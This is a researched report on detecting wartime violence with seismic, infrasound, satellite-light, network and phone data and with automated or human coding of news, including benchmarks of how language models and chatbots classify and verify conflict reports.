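To check the whole catalogue, the team compared it with Liveuamap, a website that collects reports of attacks with the help of AI and has people verify them. The two counts rose and fell together, which is good evidence that the seismic detections tracked the fighting. From February to March, the seismic count was higher on every day except 25–27 February. This is weaker evidence that hundreds of attacks went unreported, because the comparison uses daily totals and the two sources count different things. A seismometer may record a barrage of 20 shells as 20 explosions, while a news report may count it as one attack.

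Some of the 1,282 explosions were blasts at quarries and mines in the region, including the largest in the catalogue. In the 54 days before the invasion, the team recorded 53 explosions, all by day, and attributed them to quarrying and mining. After the invasion, an average of 29 a day up to 31 March accounts for about 1,040 of the 1,282. That leaves some 240 for the following seven months, or about one a day, the same as the peacetime rate. The daily count therefore could not have shown that missiles were still falling in those months. Time of day helps a little to tell attacks from quarry blasts, since quarries blast in working hours, but the missiles that hit Malyn station also struck then, at 8.40 in the morning.

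The team also measured how well the software did before anyone corrected its output. Analysts reviewed all the recordings from three days and compared their findings with the automatic detections at the threshold used for the catalogue.

| Day in 2022 | Activity | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Three quarry blasts, no war yet | 100% | 37.5% |
| 7 March | 74 explosions in heavy fighting | 94.6% | 41.9% |
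| 20 May | A few strikes, repeated signals from Belarus | 70% | Under 10% |

The high recall slightly overstates the software's performance, because the analysts counted an explosion as missed only if a person could have located it from the same recordings. Precision was low because the team deliberately set a low threshold. In heavy fighting, the software sometimes matched the P-wave of one shell with the S-wave of another and logged an explosion that never happened. On 20 May, repeated signals, probably from mining in Belarus, appeared on the grid as explosions in Ukraine. The team removed every detection located in Belarus or inside the array, then checked the rest by hand, much as analysts do with nuclear-test data. The published catalogue is therefore partly human work, and the precision of the unaided software is more relevant to anyone planning an automatic alarm. That precision counts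 any real explosion as correct, whether or not it was an attack. All three correct detections on 3 February were quarry blasts, which would have been false alarms in a system meant to detect violence.

Estimates of explosion size are rough. For the largest confirmed attack, an air strike on Chernihiv on 10 March, the team's two formulas give 352 and 3,083 kilograms of TNT. For the smallest explosions in the catalogue, they give 0.03 and 9 kilograms, a 300-fold difference. A Russian 152-millimetre shell contains 7.65 kilograms of explosive, so 9 kilograms is probably closer.

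How well these methods work in other wars depends mostly on where the sensors are. In *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, a policy brief on monitoring a ceasefire in Ukraine, Dando, Egeland and Schutte (2025) say that existing seismic stations cover the north better than the south and east, where most of the front line is. Even in the north-west, those stations generally cannot detect hand grenades or light mortars. Seismic monitoring does not pick up rifle fire at all, so it would miss the same shootings that satellites miss.

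More sensors would help detect small explosions. According to the brief, a high-quality seismometer costs around $20,000 and an infrasound instrument $10,000, though simple instruments cost as little as $600. The brief also describes a newer technique that turns a fibre-optic cable into a long row of vibration sensors, sensitive enough to detect nearby vehicles or even footsteps. This could reveal troops crossing a demilitarised zone, but only if there is a cable there.

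### Teaching software to recognise the sound of war

The Malyn method does not use machine learning. *Seismic and infrasound monitoring of military conflicts using machine learning* (Brissaud, Myklebust and colleagues, 2023), also from NORSAR, proposed a detector that learns to recognise both kinds of wave. The researchers planned to compare its accuracy and speed with the older method's on the Malyn data. NORSAR has also extended its monitoring to other places, and *Near-real time detection of conflict-related explosions or suspicious events using seismological data* (Goertz-Allmann, Dando and colleagues, 2024) reports identifying the underwater explosions at the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022. According to its *Objective War Zone Monitoring with Seismic Data*, NORSAR also monitors automatically for explosions near Ukraine's nuclear power plants and reports them to Norway's radiation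 authority.

Pásztor, Ghica and colleagues (2024), who work with infrasound stations in central and eastern Europe, have gone further in using software to identify what caused a signal. In *Machine learning categorization of infrasound detections*, they trained a classifier on more than 70,000 detections that people had sorted by cause, including thunderstorms, eruptions of Mount Etna, quarry blasts, power plants and the war in Ukraine. It reached an F1 score above 0.9, where the maximum is 1. But every signal in the test had one of the causes the classifier was trained to recognise, whereas a live station also records sounds with other causes. The group therefore retrained the classifier for live monitoring with a random selection of other signals, as Pásztor, Šindelářová and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic infrasound monitoring at the Central and Eastern European Infrasound Network*.

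The live results were more mixed. *Evaluation of automatic infrasound signal classification via Machine Learning* (Pásztor, Sindelarova and colleagues, 2025) describes the first six months at a station in Hungary. The software correctly identified signals from the war on several days. Most of the detections it labelled as war came from the expected direction, between east and north-east, but a substantial number were misclassified, probably because other sounds arrived at the same time. Thunderstorms caused the most confusion. The only precision figure, 85.7%, is for quarry blasts, and the software missed many of those. *Lessons learned from a one-year-long deployment* (Pásztor and Bondár, 2026) again reports success with quarry blasts and Etna but gives no result for the war.

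The group suggests also checking a signal's direction. This should remove many false war labels, but like the front-line filter for hot spots, it works only when the war's location is already known.

### The Kakhovka dam

The Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine collapsed in the early hours of 6 June 2023 and flooded towns and villages downstream. Russian forces held the dam, Ukrainian forces were across the river, and each government blamed the other. The dam could also have collapsed without a deliberate attack, because earlier fighting had damaged it, the reservoir was full, and water had been spilling over the top for weeks.

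Two days later, *Seismic stations detected explosion at Ukrainian dam around the time it collapsed* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, said that NORSAR had found signs of an explosion at 2.54 a.m. local time. One of the recordings came from Romania, 620 kilometres away. The energy arrived in a short pulse, as it does from an explosion. But the seismologists could place the source only to within 20–30 kilometres, and they could not tell what had caused it. Volker Oye of NORSAR pointed out that they rarely saw explosions in that part of Ukraine, so an unrelated one then would be an unusual coincidence. His argument is sensible, but it depends on how often explosions occur there, not on the recorded waves.

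Euromaidan Press' *Seismic signals indicate Kakhovka dam explosion* (2023) reports that NORSAR also found a weaker signal from the direction of the dam at about 2.35. Liashchuk, Andrushchenko and Kolesnykov, scientists at Ukraine's monitoring centre, presumably studied the same event later in *Detection of an explosion at the Kakhovka HPP dam*, which times it at 2.34 and 50 seconds. On the Malyn recordings, it overlapped with waves from an earthquake near Tonga. They separated the two by frequency, since waves from a nearby source contain much faster vibrations. The locations from ground waves and from infrasound were 19 kilometres apart.

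They then ruled out causes other than an explosion. Earthquakes below magnitude 3 do not usually produce detectable infrasound, but this event did at a magnitude of only 1. Water rushing through a broken dam rumbles for hours or days, whereas this signal was brief. They estimated the explosion at 767 kilograms of TNT from the ground waves and 914 from the infrasound, and they take the agreement as support for both methods. That support is weaker than it seems, because the two formulas Dando's team used around Kyiv would give roughly 50 and 550 kilograms for a magnitude of 1.

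NORSAR now describes the two explosions as potential triggers for the collapse. Dando and colleagues go further in their 2025 policy brief, written with ceasefires in mind, and say that seismology helped to establish that explosives almost certainly destroyed the dam. That may well be right, but establishing it also requires evidence about the condition of the dam and the location of the charge. Identifying who set off the charge is harder still, and they accept that seismology cannot establish culpability on its own.

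### Towns that go dark

The VIIRS instrument, which records the heat of fires, also has a channel sensitive enough to measure street lamps and lit windows. NASA processes images from this channel into a product called Black Marble. To look for signs of war, researchers compare a place's brightness with that of the same month in earlier years, so that the long nights of winter do not count as a change.

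*Nighttime lights as a proxy for conflict intensity and infrastructure recovery*, a preprint on Yemen and Ukraine, uses monthly averages in this way. Average brightness fell by 53.3% in Yemen after the war there escalated and by 21.0% in Ukraine. The preprint also uses a statistical method to find sudden breaks in each province's record. These breaks matched the start of air attacks in 85.7% of Yemen's provinces but only 51.9% of Ukraine's, even though the war in Ukraine is the largest in Europe since 1945. As with the burn-scar tests in Sudan, the figures do not show how often the method would raise a false alarm in a peaceful province.

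Darkness can also have little to do with damage. Xu, Barbot and Wang (2024), in *Remote sensing through the fog of war*, compared Ukraine's night-time lights in January 2022 and January 2023. Most of the territory under Ukrainian control had gone dark, while Poland, Romania and Moldova looked much as before, so the change was clearly specific to Ukraine. The explanations Xu's team offers are blackout rules against air raids, curfews that kept cars off the roads, and the departure of millions of people. Russian strikes on the power grid had dimmed the western city of Lviv in stages. Russian-occupied cities such as Donetsk and Luhansk stayed lit.

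A single drop in light is hard to interpret. Lysychansk became darker after Russian forces captured it, but so did Kherson when Ukrainian forces liberated it. In Popular Science's *Seismic sensors reveal the true intensity of explosions in Ukraine*, Ranjay Shrestha, who works on Black Marble at NASA, warns that some Ukrainians switched off their lights to hide from aircraft, which an analyst without information from the ground might mistake for damage to the power supply.

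Storms, power station faults and fuel shortages can also black out a town in peacetime. The preprint's statistical model accounts for the price of diesel in Yemen, presumably because many people there run generators. Comparing a town with nearby towns is often the most useful check. A grid failure is likely if a whole region goes dark at once, but a single dark town among lit ones needs another explanation, which may only be a broken transformer.

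### Internet outages and silent phones

Monitors anywhere in the world can detect an internet outage within minutes. Networks constantly announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and if a region loses its connection, its announcements may disappear. Monitors can also send short test messages to addresses in the region and count the replies, or track how much traffic the region sends to large websites. Comparing these measurements helps narrow down the cause. If a network is still announcing its addresses but few of them reply, the main connection is probably intact and the fault is closer to people's homes, often because the power is off.

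An internet outage does not by itself show that violence has occurred. Shelling can cut a cable, but so can an excavator or a ship's anchor. Governments order shutdowns to hide violence, but also to stop pupils from cheating in national exams. The location of an outage is often imprecise because one block of IP addresses may serve customers in several towns.

Mobile-phone records show more directly what people are doing. An operator knows which mast each phone has used and when, and can count phones without revealing who owns them. The number of calls may jump in the minutes after an explosion, and hundreds of phones may move out of a district along the same road. All the phones in a village may also stop connecting to the network, which might be the only one of these signals to appear after a massacre carried out with rifles alone.

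Phone activity in a village may also stop because a mast has lost power, and a storm can both knock out masts and send people out of town. Weekends and fixed holidays are easier to account for, because an analyst can compare the day with similar past days. That doesn't work for a football final or an evacuation ahead of a flood. Access to the records is a larger problem, because they belong to phone companies, which need the government's permission to operate. Outsiders may therefore be least likely to obtain them when the government's own forces are doing the killing.

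| Signal | What it can show | Latency | Coverage | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic waves | Time, place and rough size of an explosion | Minutes | Small explosions only near suitable sensors | Quarry blasts, distant events placed on the wrong spot |
| Infrasound | An explosion and its direction, a better location if combined with seismic waves | Minutes, plus the sound's travel time | Hundreds of kilometres in favourable wind | Thunderstorms |
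| Night-time light | Loss of power, people or normal activity, and later recovery | A day at best, a month with monthly averages | Worldwide, but little use where there was little light before | Power cuts, lights switched off on purpose |
| Internet outages | Loss of connection | Minutes | Worldwide, but weak where few people are online | Power cuts, cable faults, ordered shutdowns |
| Mobile-phone activity | Flight, sudden calls or silence | Minutes to days, depending on the operator | Only where people have phones and operators share data | Holidays, large gatherings, storms, masts without power |

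## Detecting violence from news reports and posts

A written report can record who attacked whom, which none of the sensors described so far can do. It may also describe a shooting that caused no fire, rubble or tremor. But a report exists only if somebody learned of the attack and wrote about it, and software then has to work out from the wording what happened, where and when.

### From an article to an event record

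In an invented news item, an army spokesman in the capital announces on Thursday that gunmen killed 12 farmers near the village of Tolmi on Tuesday, three years after a massacre there in which 40 people died. A monitoring system has to turn this item into one row of a database.

The great majority of articles have nothing to do with violence, so the system first filters them out. A simple filter searches for words such as "killed". A classifier trained on articles that people have sorted works better, because journalists also use the vocabulary of war when they write about football matches, films and anniversaries.

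Next the system extracts who did what to whom, where and when. The item about Tolmi offers a plausible wrong answer for each field:

| Field | Correct entry | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Tuesday | Thursday, when the spokesman spoke |
| Place | Near Tolmi | The capital |
| Attackers | Unidentified gunmen | The army |
| Deaths | 12 | 40, or 52 |

To put the event on a map, the software looks up "Tolmi" in a list of place names, which may contain several villages with that name. *Lost in Space* (Lee, Liu and Ward, 2016) lists the low accuracy of locations among the main unsolved problems of automated coding.

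The system then has to remove duplicates. On Friday another outlet may report 15 deaths "in the Tolmi area", and the software must determine whether this is the same attack. It usually compares dates, places and participants, and merges records that are similar enough. If the matching is too strict, one massacre may be recorded three times, and if it is too loose, two attacks on the same village in one week may be recorded as one. Copies of a single report are also not independent evidence for it.

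Finally, the system assigns each event to a category in a codebook, a manual that defines the categories and explains how to treat doubtful cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist on hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. In the scheme it uses, announcing the strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is yielding. The people and most of the words are the same in all three cases, which makes them hard to tell apart. Similarly, a conflict monitor has to distinguish an army that threatens to storm a town from one that has stormed it.

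The software processes social media posts in the same steps, but they contain less information. A post may appear within minutes of an attack but contain only the words "they are shooting again", with no place or date, or a video with hardly any text. Users also repost old footage, and some post fabrications.

### Software and people as coders

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, automates the whole process. Its software scans news from around the world, sorts the records into 20 main categories, which include cooperation and diplomacy as well as violence, and publishes new ones every 15 minutes. Code 203 covers ethnic cleansing. *A complex network analysis of ethnic conflicts and human rights violations* (2017), which used the records under that code, notes that a very small fraction contain the right keywords but report no ethnic cleansing. Some of these came from articles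 about the absence of ethnic violence.

ACLED and UCDP rely on people. ACLED employs about 200 regional experts, who use maps and images as well as text and review each other's work in several rounds. *CEHA* (2024), a paper on conflict events in the Horn of Africa, gives the sizes of the three databases.

| | Coded by | Records | New data | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | Software | 563 million | Every 15 minutes | Political interactions of many kinds |
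| ACLED | People | 1.3 million | Weekly | Political violence and protest |
| UCDP | People | 350,000 | Monthly, as preliminary data | Deadly organised violence |

GDELT is larger than the human-coded datasets presumably mostly because it covers more subjects and contains duplicates. Its size therefore does not mean that the human coders miss most of the world's violence. GDELT may record one event several times if several outlets cover it. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) describes a partial remedy, keeping only events from the opening paragraphs of articles and counting each event once.

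The trade-off between the two approaches was already clear in 2013. Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013) compared GDELT with ICEWS, another automated system, on protests in Egypt and Turkey and fighting in Syria, and found many false positives in GDELT. Beieler (2013) accepted that GDELT was noisy but argued that it probably missed fewer real events than other datasets. Both may be right, and a system with more false positives but fewer missed events is better suited to helping an analyst decide where to look than to counting attacks. Neither could measure the errors properly because, as Predictive Heuristics admitted, nobody had good ground truth for event data.

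Hand-coded databases can also differ enormously. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP recorded 28. The gap probably reflects which gang killings each project's definitions include, rather than careless coding. A detector that reproduced one database perfectly would therefore score badly against the other. When ACLED's researchers published a comparison that favoured their own data, Öberg (2025) replied for UCDP that they had misstated UCDP's definitions and coding rules.

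*LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely software can reproduce ACLED's coding. The team, which included ACLED staff, assembled 39,786 events from January 2024 to January 2025, each with a news article in one of 20 languages. They left out sources with too little text, such as posts that were mostly pictures. For each event, the software had to choose among 25 event types, fill in details such as the number of deaths, and pick the participants from a list of 10,707 people, groups and organisations.

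The best system not trained on ACLED's records reached an F1 score of 58.3%. Fairly small language models trained on those records scored about 20 points higher. The untrained systems were especially poor at identifying the participants, scoring 45.7%, 37 points below the best trained system. Training may help less as a war goes on, because new armed groups keep appearing. In the later articles used for testing, 44.3% of the participants were absent from the earlier articles used for training.

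These scores understate how well the software would detect violence. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly, so a system could detect a massacre and still lose marks for naming the wrong militia. But every article in the dataset described a real event, so the test did not measure how often the software would report a massacre when the article described none.

A language model can also work directly from the codebook. He et al. gave the codebook to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Given only the category names, the models could tell conflict from cooperation with an average F1 of 0.893. For the 15 detailed categories, their score rose from 0.457 with names alone to 0.633 with full definitions, examples and rules. This was well above the score of an older program that matches words and phrases against a dictionary, but below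 the 0.824 of a specialised system with hand-written rules.

He and colleagues then listed the same codebook entries in reverse order, and 21.2% of the answers in a sample of 312 changed. An organisation that only reorganised its codebook could therefore record a surge in threats or assaults that had not happened. To avoid this, it would have to recode the old articles along with the new ones.

GDELT Cloud, a newer service that uses GDELT's stream of articles, generates conflict records automatically and sorts them by rules modelled on ACLED's codebook. Its documentation describes the coding as a beta version whose accuracy and coverage should improve.

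### Battles mistaken for attacks on civilians

The most important distinction in the codebook for finding massacres is between a battle and an attack on civilians. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested how well six language models tell the two apart. They took 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, half involving state forces and half other actors. They gave the models ACLED's short note on each event and asked them to classify it as one of six types: violence against civilians, battle, explosion, protest, riot or "strategic development", which includes arrests and troop deployments.

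Four of the models were general-purpose, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had extra training on 81,104 African events from ACLED. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Cameroon and the second is for Nigeria.

| Model | Accuracy | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% / 65.4% | 18.3% / 11.3% | 0% / 0% |
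| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% / 78.5% | 10.3% / 6.1% | 0% / 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% / 76.0% | 4.1% / 1.2% | 1.7% / 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% / 79.3% | 4.7% / 0.7% | 1.7% / 1.1% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% / 97.2% | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% / 97.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.8% / 0.4% |

Labelling a battle as an attack on civilians can set off a false alarm about a massacre and lead to wrongful accusations against the soldiers or rebels who fought it. Labelling an attack on civilians as a battle hides a possible war crime. The general models mostly made the first kind of error, which is safer if a person checks every alarm. Gemma and Llama scored zero for the second kind, but they could still have mislabelled an attack on civilians as a riot or a strategic development.

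Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help. OLMo mislabelled 38 of Cameroon's 339 battles as attacks on civilians when given five examples, up from 14 with none. Llama's errors became evenly balanced with five examples, partly because it mislabelled fewer battles (12 instead of 35) and partly because it labelled 13 real attacks on civilians as battles, a mistake it had not made without examples. A monitoring group might well prefer the unbalanced errors Llama made without examples.

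Muki and Owolabi also looked for bias towards governments. All six models were less likely to report violence against civilians when the event involved state forces. In Nigeria the gap was 36 percentage points for Llama and still about 31 for the two specially trained models, which the researchers take as evidence of a deep-seated assumption that states act legitimately. That conclusion is too strong, because the gap is measured without comparing the models' answers with the correct ones. AfroConfliBERT got only 28 of the 1,000 Nigerian events wrong, and even if every error had widened its gap, they would explain less than six points of it. The other 25 or so points must already be in ACLED's labels, and may reflect who attacks civilians in Nigeria or whose attacks get reported.

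Comparing the models only on real attacks on civilians gives a better idea of the bias. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised such attacks 22.5 points less often when state forces were responsible. The difference was 6.6 points for AfroConfliLLAMA and 4.0 for AfroConfliBERT, though AfroConfliBERT's could be due to chance. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT was 8.4 points more likely to wrongly report an attack on civilians when state forces were involved. Special training therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the remaining bias did not always favour the state.

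Loaded wording affected the models too. Inserting "violating human rights" into notes from Cameroon changed four of six labels (66.7%), the highest rate in the study, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. The Nigerian results are more reliable. There, "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of 114 labels and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for trivial edits such as replacing one weekday with another. In Cameroon, trivial edits changed 12.2% of labels, and the same two phrases did not change significantly more.

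Some of the changes may have been correct, since whether an attack was unprovoked can affect whether it counts as a battle. But government spokesmen and rebel media choose such words deliberately, so whoever writes the report can influence a model that gives those words too much weight. The two specially trained models changed their labels much less often, and AfroConfliBERT changed none in Cameroon.

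The models' explanations did little to show why a label had changed. When an edit changed Mistral's answer, the model usually gave a new reason, but it mentioned the edited words in only 8.3% of cases. Confidence scores were more useful. When Mistral's less certain answers for Cameroon were sent to people for review, the remaining answers were 81% accurate, but people had to review 47% of the events.

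ACLED's notes are much easier for a model to interpret than raw news, because somebody has already established that an event took place, separated it from other events and described it in a few sentences. The specially trained models had also learned from notes in the same house style, and Muki and Owolabi found signs that this helped the models. In 8 of 20 events they examined closely, a punctuation mark influenced AfroConfliBERT's answer most. The model would probably be less accurate on a local newspaper article or a post.

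The general models in the study are very small, chosen for speed and low cost, so its results don't show how well the best current models would do. Larger models are usually better at applying definitions and may be less affected by loaded phrases. But size alone may not be enough. Semnani's team tested systems that had not been trained on ACLED's records, including some based on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and they did much worse than far smaller models that had been. Neither study tested a frontier model from 2026.

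### Records that arrive late

Even human-coded conflict data is incomplete in the first weeks after an event, when people need it most. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's database every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. More than half appeared within two weeks. About 84% had appeared after 20 weeks and 90% after 100 weeks, although many of the long delays came from large batches of old events uploaded late.

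When the team first downloaded the database on 30 June 2024, it listed 445 events for the week beginning 17 June. By December, the count for that week had risen to 870. The most recent weeks in such a database therefore nearly always look calmer than they were, and an escalation can at first look like a lull.

Statisticians correct for this kind of delay by nowcasting, which they used for case counts during the Covid-19 pandemic. In its simplest form, the estimate is

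$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_d}{F(d)}$$

where *n* is the number of events recorded *d* weeks after they happened and *F* is the share that has usually arrived by then. If about 51% of events usually arrive in time for the first count, 445 recorded events suggest about 870 real ones. Razakason and colleagues regard this as the next step and have not yet built such a correction. A difficulty is that *F* comes from ordinary weeks. If an army cuts a region's communications before attacking it, fewer reports than usual arrive on time, and the formula underestimates the violence.

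Delays also vary by place and type of event. In Sudan, most events that appeared fairly promptly did so in the first five weeks, while in Cameroon the chance of an event being added peaked around week 13. Events with more deaths generally appeared sooner, which is encouraging for detecting massacres. But after allowing for differences between countries, battles and violence against civilians were the least likely types to appear early. Battles had appeared quickly in the raw figures, presumably because many took place in countries with fast reporting.

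Some records arrive years too late to trigger an alarm. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan from a single source, each more than 40 weeks old. That is more than twice the study's count of 1,738 events there for all of 2023. Until that day, correct alarms about the added events would have been counted as false.

The study measures only when an event first appears in the database. It does not track later revisions of the death toll, and it cannot include events that are never recorded. These missing events may explain why records unexpectedly arrived more slowly where journalists censored themselves less. Razakason's team suggests that self-censorship may suppress some reports altogether, so there is no late record to count.

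### Places that few reporters cover

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared the number of English-language articles in GDELT with the number of ACLED events in 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026. Israel had 63.9 articles per event, Ukraine 4.21, South Sudan 1.02 and Myanmar 0.29. If articles were spread at random over Myanmar's events, about three-quarters of the events would have none. A large massacre would attract more attention, but a system that monitors only English-language news would still miss much of the violence there. Reports in Burmese would fill part of the gap if the system could process them.

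Nemkova then tested whether language models reason differently about neglected wars by asking them to forecast whether deaths in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. Given only the country and the dates, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o did not predict a rise in any of the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred. A simple statistical model that used recent figures on deaths and events, but not the country's identity, had a higher overall F1 (0.402) than Llama (0.374) or GPT-4o (0.333).

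That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the language models had no recent figures. But when Nemkova gave them event counts for three earlier months, their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. The language models seem to have been bad at interpreting the numbers, although the statistical model still had more detailed and more recent ones.

Nemkova attributes the pattern to media coverage, but this explanation is less convincing. Llama also predicted a rise in every case from Ukraine and from Israel, the most heavily covered country, so its answers seem to follow a country's reputation for violence more than the amount written about it. If this tendency carries over from forecasting to detection, such a model would be too likely to accept a false report of a massacre in Somalia and to reject a true one from Poland.

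Coverage also varies within countries. *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence* (Hammond and Weidmann, 2014) compared GDELT with two hand-coded datasets, and Muki and Owolabi cite it as evidence that automated systems reproduce the geographic bias in news reporting. Hand-coding does not remove this bias, because the coders also depend on what others have reported. Razakason and colleagues describe a study of state terror in Guatemala which found that newspapers concentrated on the cities, human-rights groups concentrated on incidents with many victims, and eyewitnesses interviewed later mostly described violence in the countryside.

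Mobile phones can create a similar bias. Researchers found more recorded violence in African areas with phone coverage and argued that phones helped armed groups organise. Weidmann objected that phones may instead help news of attacks reach journalists. The researchers replied that the link also held for attacks with many deaths, which people tend to report with or without a phone signal. Their reply eases this concern for the largest massacres, but small attacks in places without coverage could still go unrecorded.

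When news of a remote attack gets out, the reported death toll may be more reliable than the reported location. Weidmann compared media-based records from Afghanistan with the military's incident reports and found that the casualty figures agreed fairly well. But for remote or very insecure areas, the media reports often named only the district or province, so an investigator would still need imagery or witnesses to find the village.

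## General-purpose assistants and agents that meet signs of war

Signs of war can also reach software that nobody designed to look for them. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions on any subject. Agents run on the same language models but also operate other software and send messages, often without a person approving each step. Suppose a haulage company uses an agent to book lorries. A port's booking system stops responding, a supplier sends an automatic reply that its office is closed until further notice, and a driver writes that the bridge is gone. A war would explain all three events, but so would a flood, or several unrelated problems, such as a computer fault at the port and a bridge closed by engineers. The agent's job is only to find another lorry, but it has to notice that the events may share a cause.

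A human dispatcher would probably have seen the week's news and could ring the driver. The agent's knowledge comes from training data that end at a cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can mix outdated facts into its reasoning when nobody allows for that date. An agent often also lacks a source independent of the messages that raised the suspicion. Broadcasters' fact-checkers had one in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and internet access there was limited. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, they matched Israeli military video with satellite images to map the nuclear sites under attack. An agent also cannot be sure that its input is real, because drills, novels, frauds and software tests can all contain the same words as genuine messages.

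Researchers have mostly tested how chatbots answer direct questions about the news. Answering such questions is easier than noticing signs of war unprompted, in the middle of other work, and judging what they mean. None of the audits and benchmarks described here directly tests the harder task, but they document errors that an agent doing it would probably make too.

### Denying an event that came after the training data

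On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When *Wired* magazine asked several chatbots about it hours later, ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. That version's training data ended in September 2024. *Wired* called such answers expected behaviour, but the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagrees. When the Review's researchers asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, although nobody could have retrained the model in two days.

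CJR therefore blames the way chatbots decide whether to search. Searching is slow and expensive, so most chatbots do it only when an automatic routing step estimates that a question needs fresh information. This explanation is persuasive, though by 5 January there was also far more information for a search to find. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, also answered that the raid had not happened. A spokesman said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing effort on it. If routing systems often flag surprising questions as fraud, they may work worst in the first hours of a war.

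When a search does run, it corrects most of this error. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026, each about a detail from a BBC story published that day. In a comparison, the chatbots scored 89–97% with search on and 51–61% with it off, where guessing would score 20%. The conditions were favourable, because BBC stories are easy to find online and the correct answer was always among the options. In a smaller test without options, accuracy was 16–17 points lower.

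An agent has the further problem that nobody has asked it about a war. A user who asks whether the United States has invaded Venezuela gives the system a reason to search, but the haulage agent receives a message about a bridge, and the obvious search is for another route. Its operator, the company or person that deploys it, could reduce the risk that it misses a war by supplying the date and the main headlines at the start of each task.

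### Treating a failed search as proof of peace

Perplexity's answer about Venezuela also stated that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. Records that end in late 2025 cannot include a raid in January 2026, so its absence from them was not evidence of whether it happened.

How much a lack of reports should count depends on how likely a report would have been. Let *p* be the probability of an attack before the search, and *r* the chance that the search would find a report if the attack had happened. Ignoring false reports, the probability of an attack after a search that finds nothing is

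$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{1 - p\,r}$$

Suppose *p* is 50%. In a capital full of journalists, *r* might be 95%, and finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. For an attack in Myanmar, where Nemkova found few English-language articles, *r* might be 25%, and finding nothing lowers it only to 43%. For a model that relies on memory to judge an event that happened after its training cutoff, *r* is zero and the probability should stay at 50%.

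Searches fail most often for the kind of place where a massacre could go unnoticed. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, 38.8% of the errors occurred because the search didn't find relevant material, and these errors clustered around local events and little-known names. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages, and many of the Hindi failures involved village incidents or local administration. Often the search returned an English page on the same subject with different details, and the chatbot answered from that page. In the same way, a question about a new massacre could lead to an article about an older one nearby.

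An empty search should make an assistant less likely to give a verdict, but it may not. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had language models write 92 news stories containing errors, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, and then asked models to check individual claims. When they gave GPT-4 the results of a Google search, it judged more claims, getting more right but also more wrong. Even when the search had returned nothing, it usually gave a verdict. These models are old, and current ones may behave differently, but the experiment shows why a search tool alone is not enough. The assistant also needs some estimate of *r*, which it could base on whether the place normally produces news and whether its communications are working.

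### Confirming false reports and misdating pictures

During the Israel–Iran fighting of June 2025, many users of X asked Grok, the chatbot built into the site, whether war footage was real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict. One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport had 6.8 million views, and Grok answered 312 requests about it. Before other users attached a correction to the video, 31% of the answers confirmed damage at Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, in some cases citing captions that did not appear in the video.

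The contradictions were a warning that the answers had little basis, but each user normally saw only one answer. Asking the same question several times would expose this kind of failure with little effort, though not an error that the model makes every time.

Live search can even lead an assistant to accept a fake. When users asked about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited accurate CBS News and CNN reports of real Iranian strikes and concluded that the footage seemed authentic. Reports of an attack on a city make a picture of damage there more plausible, but they don't show where the picture came from.

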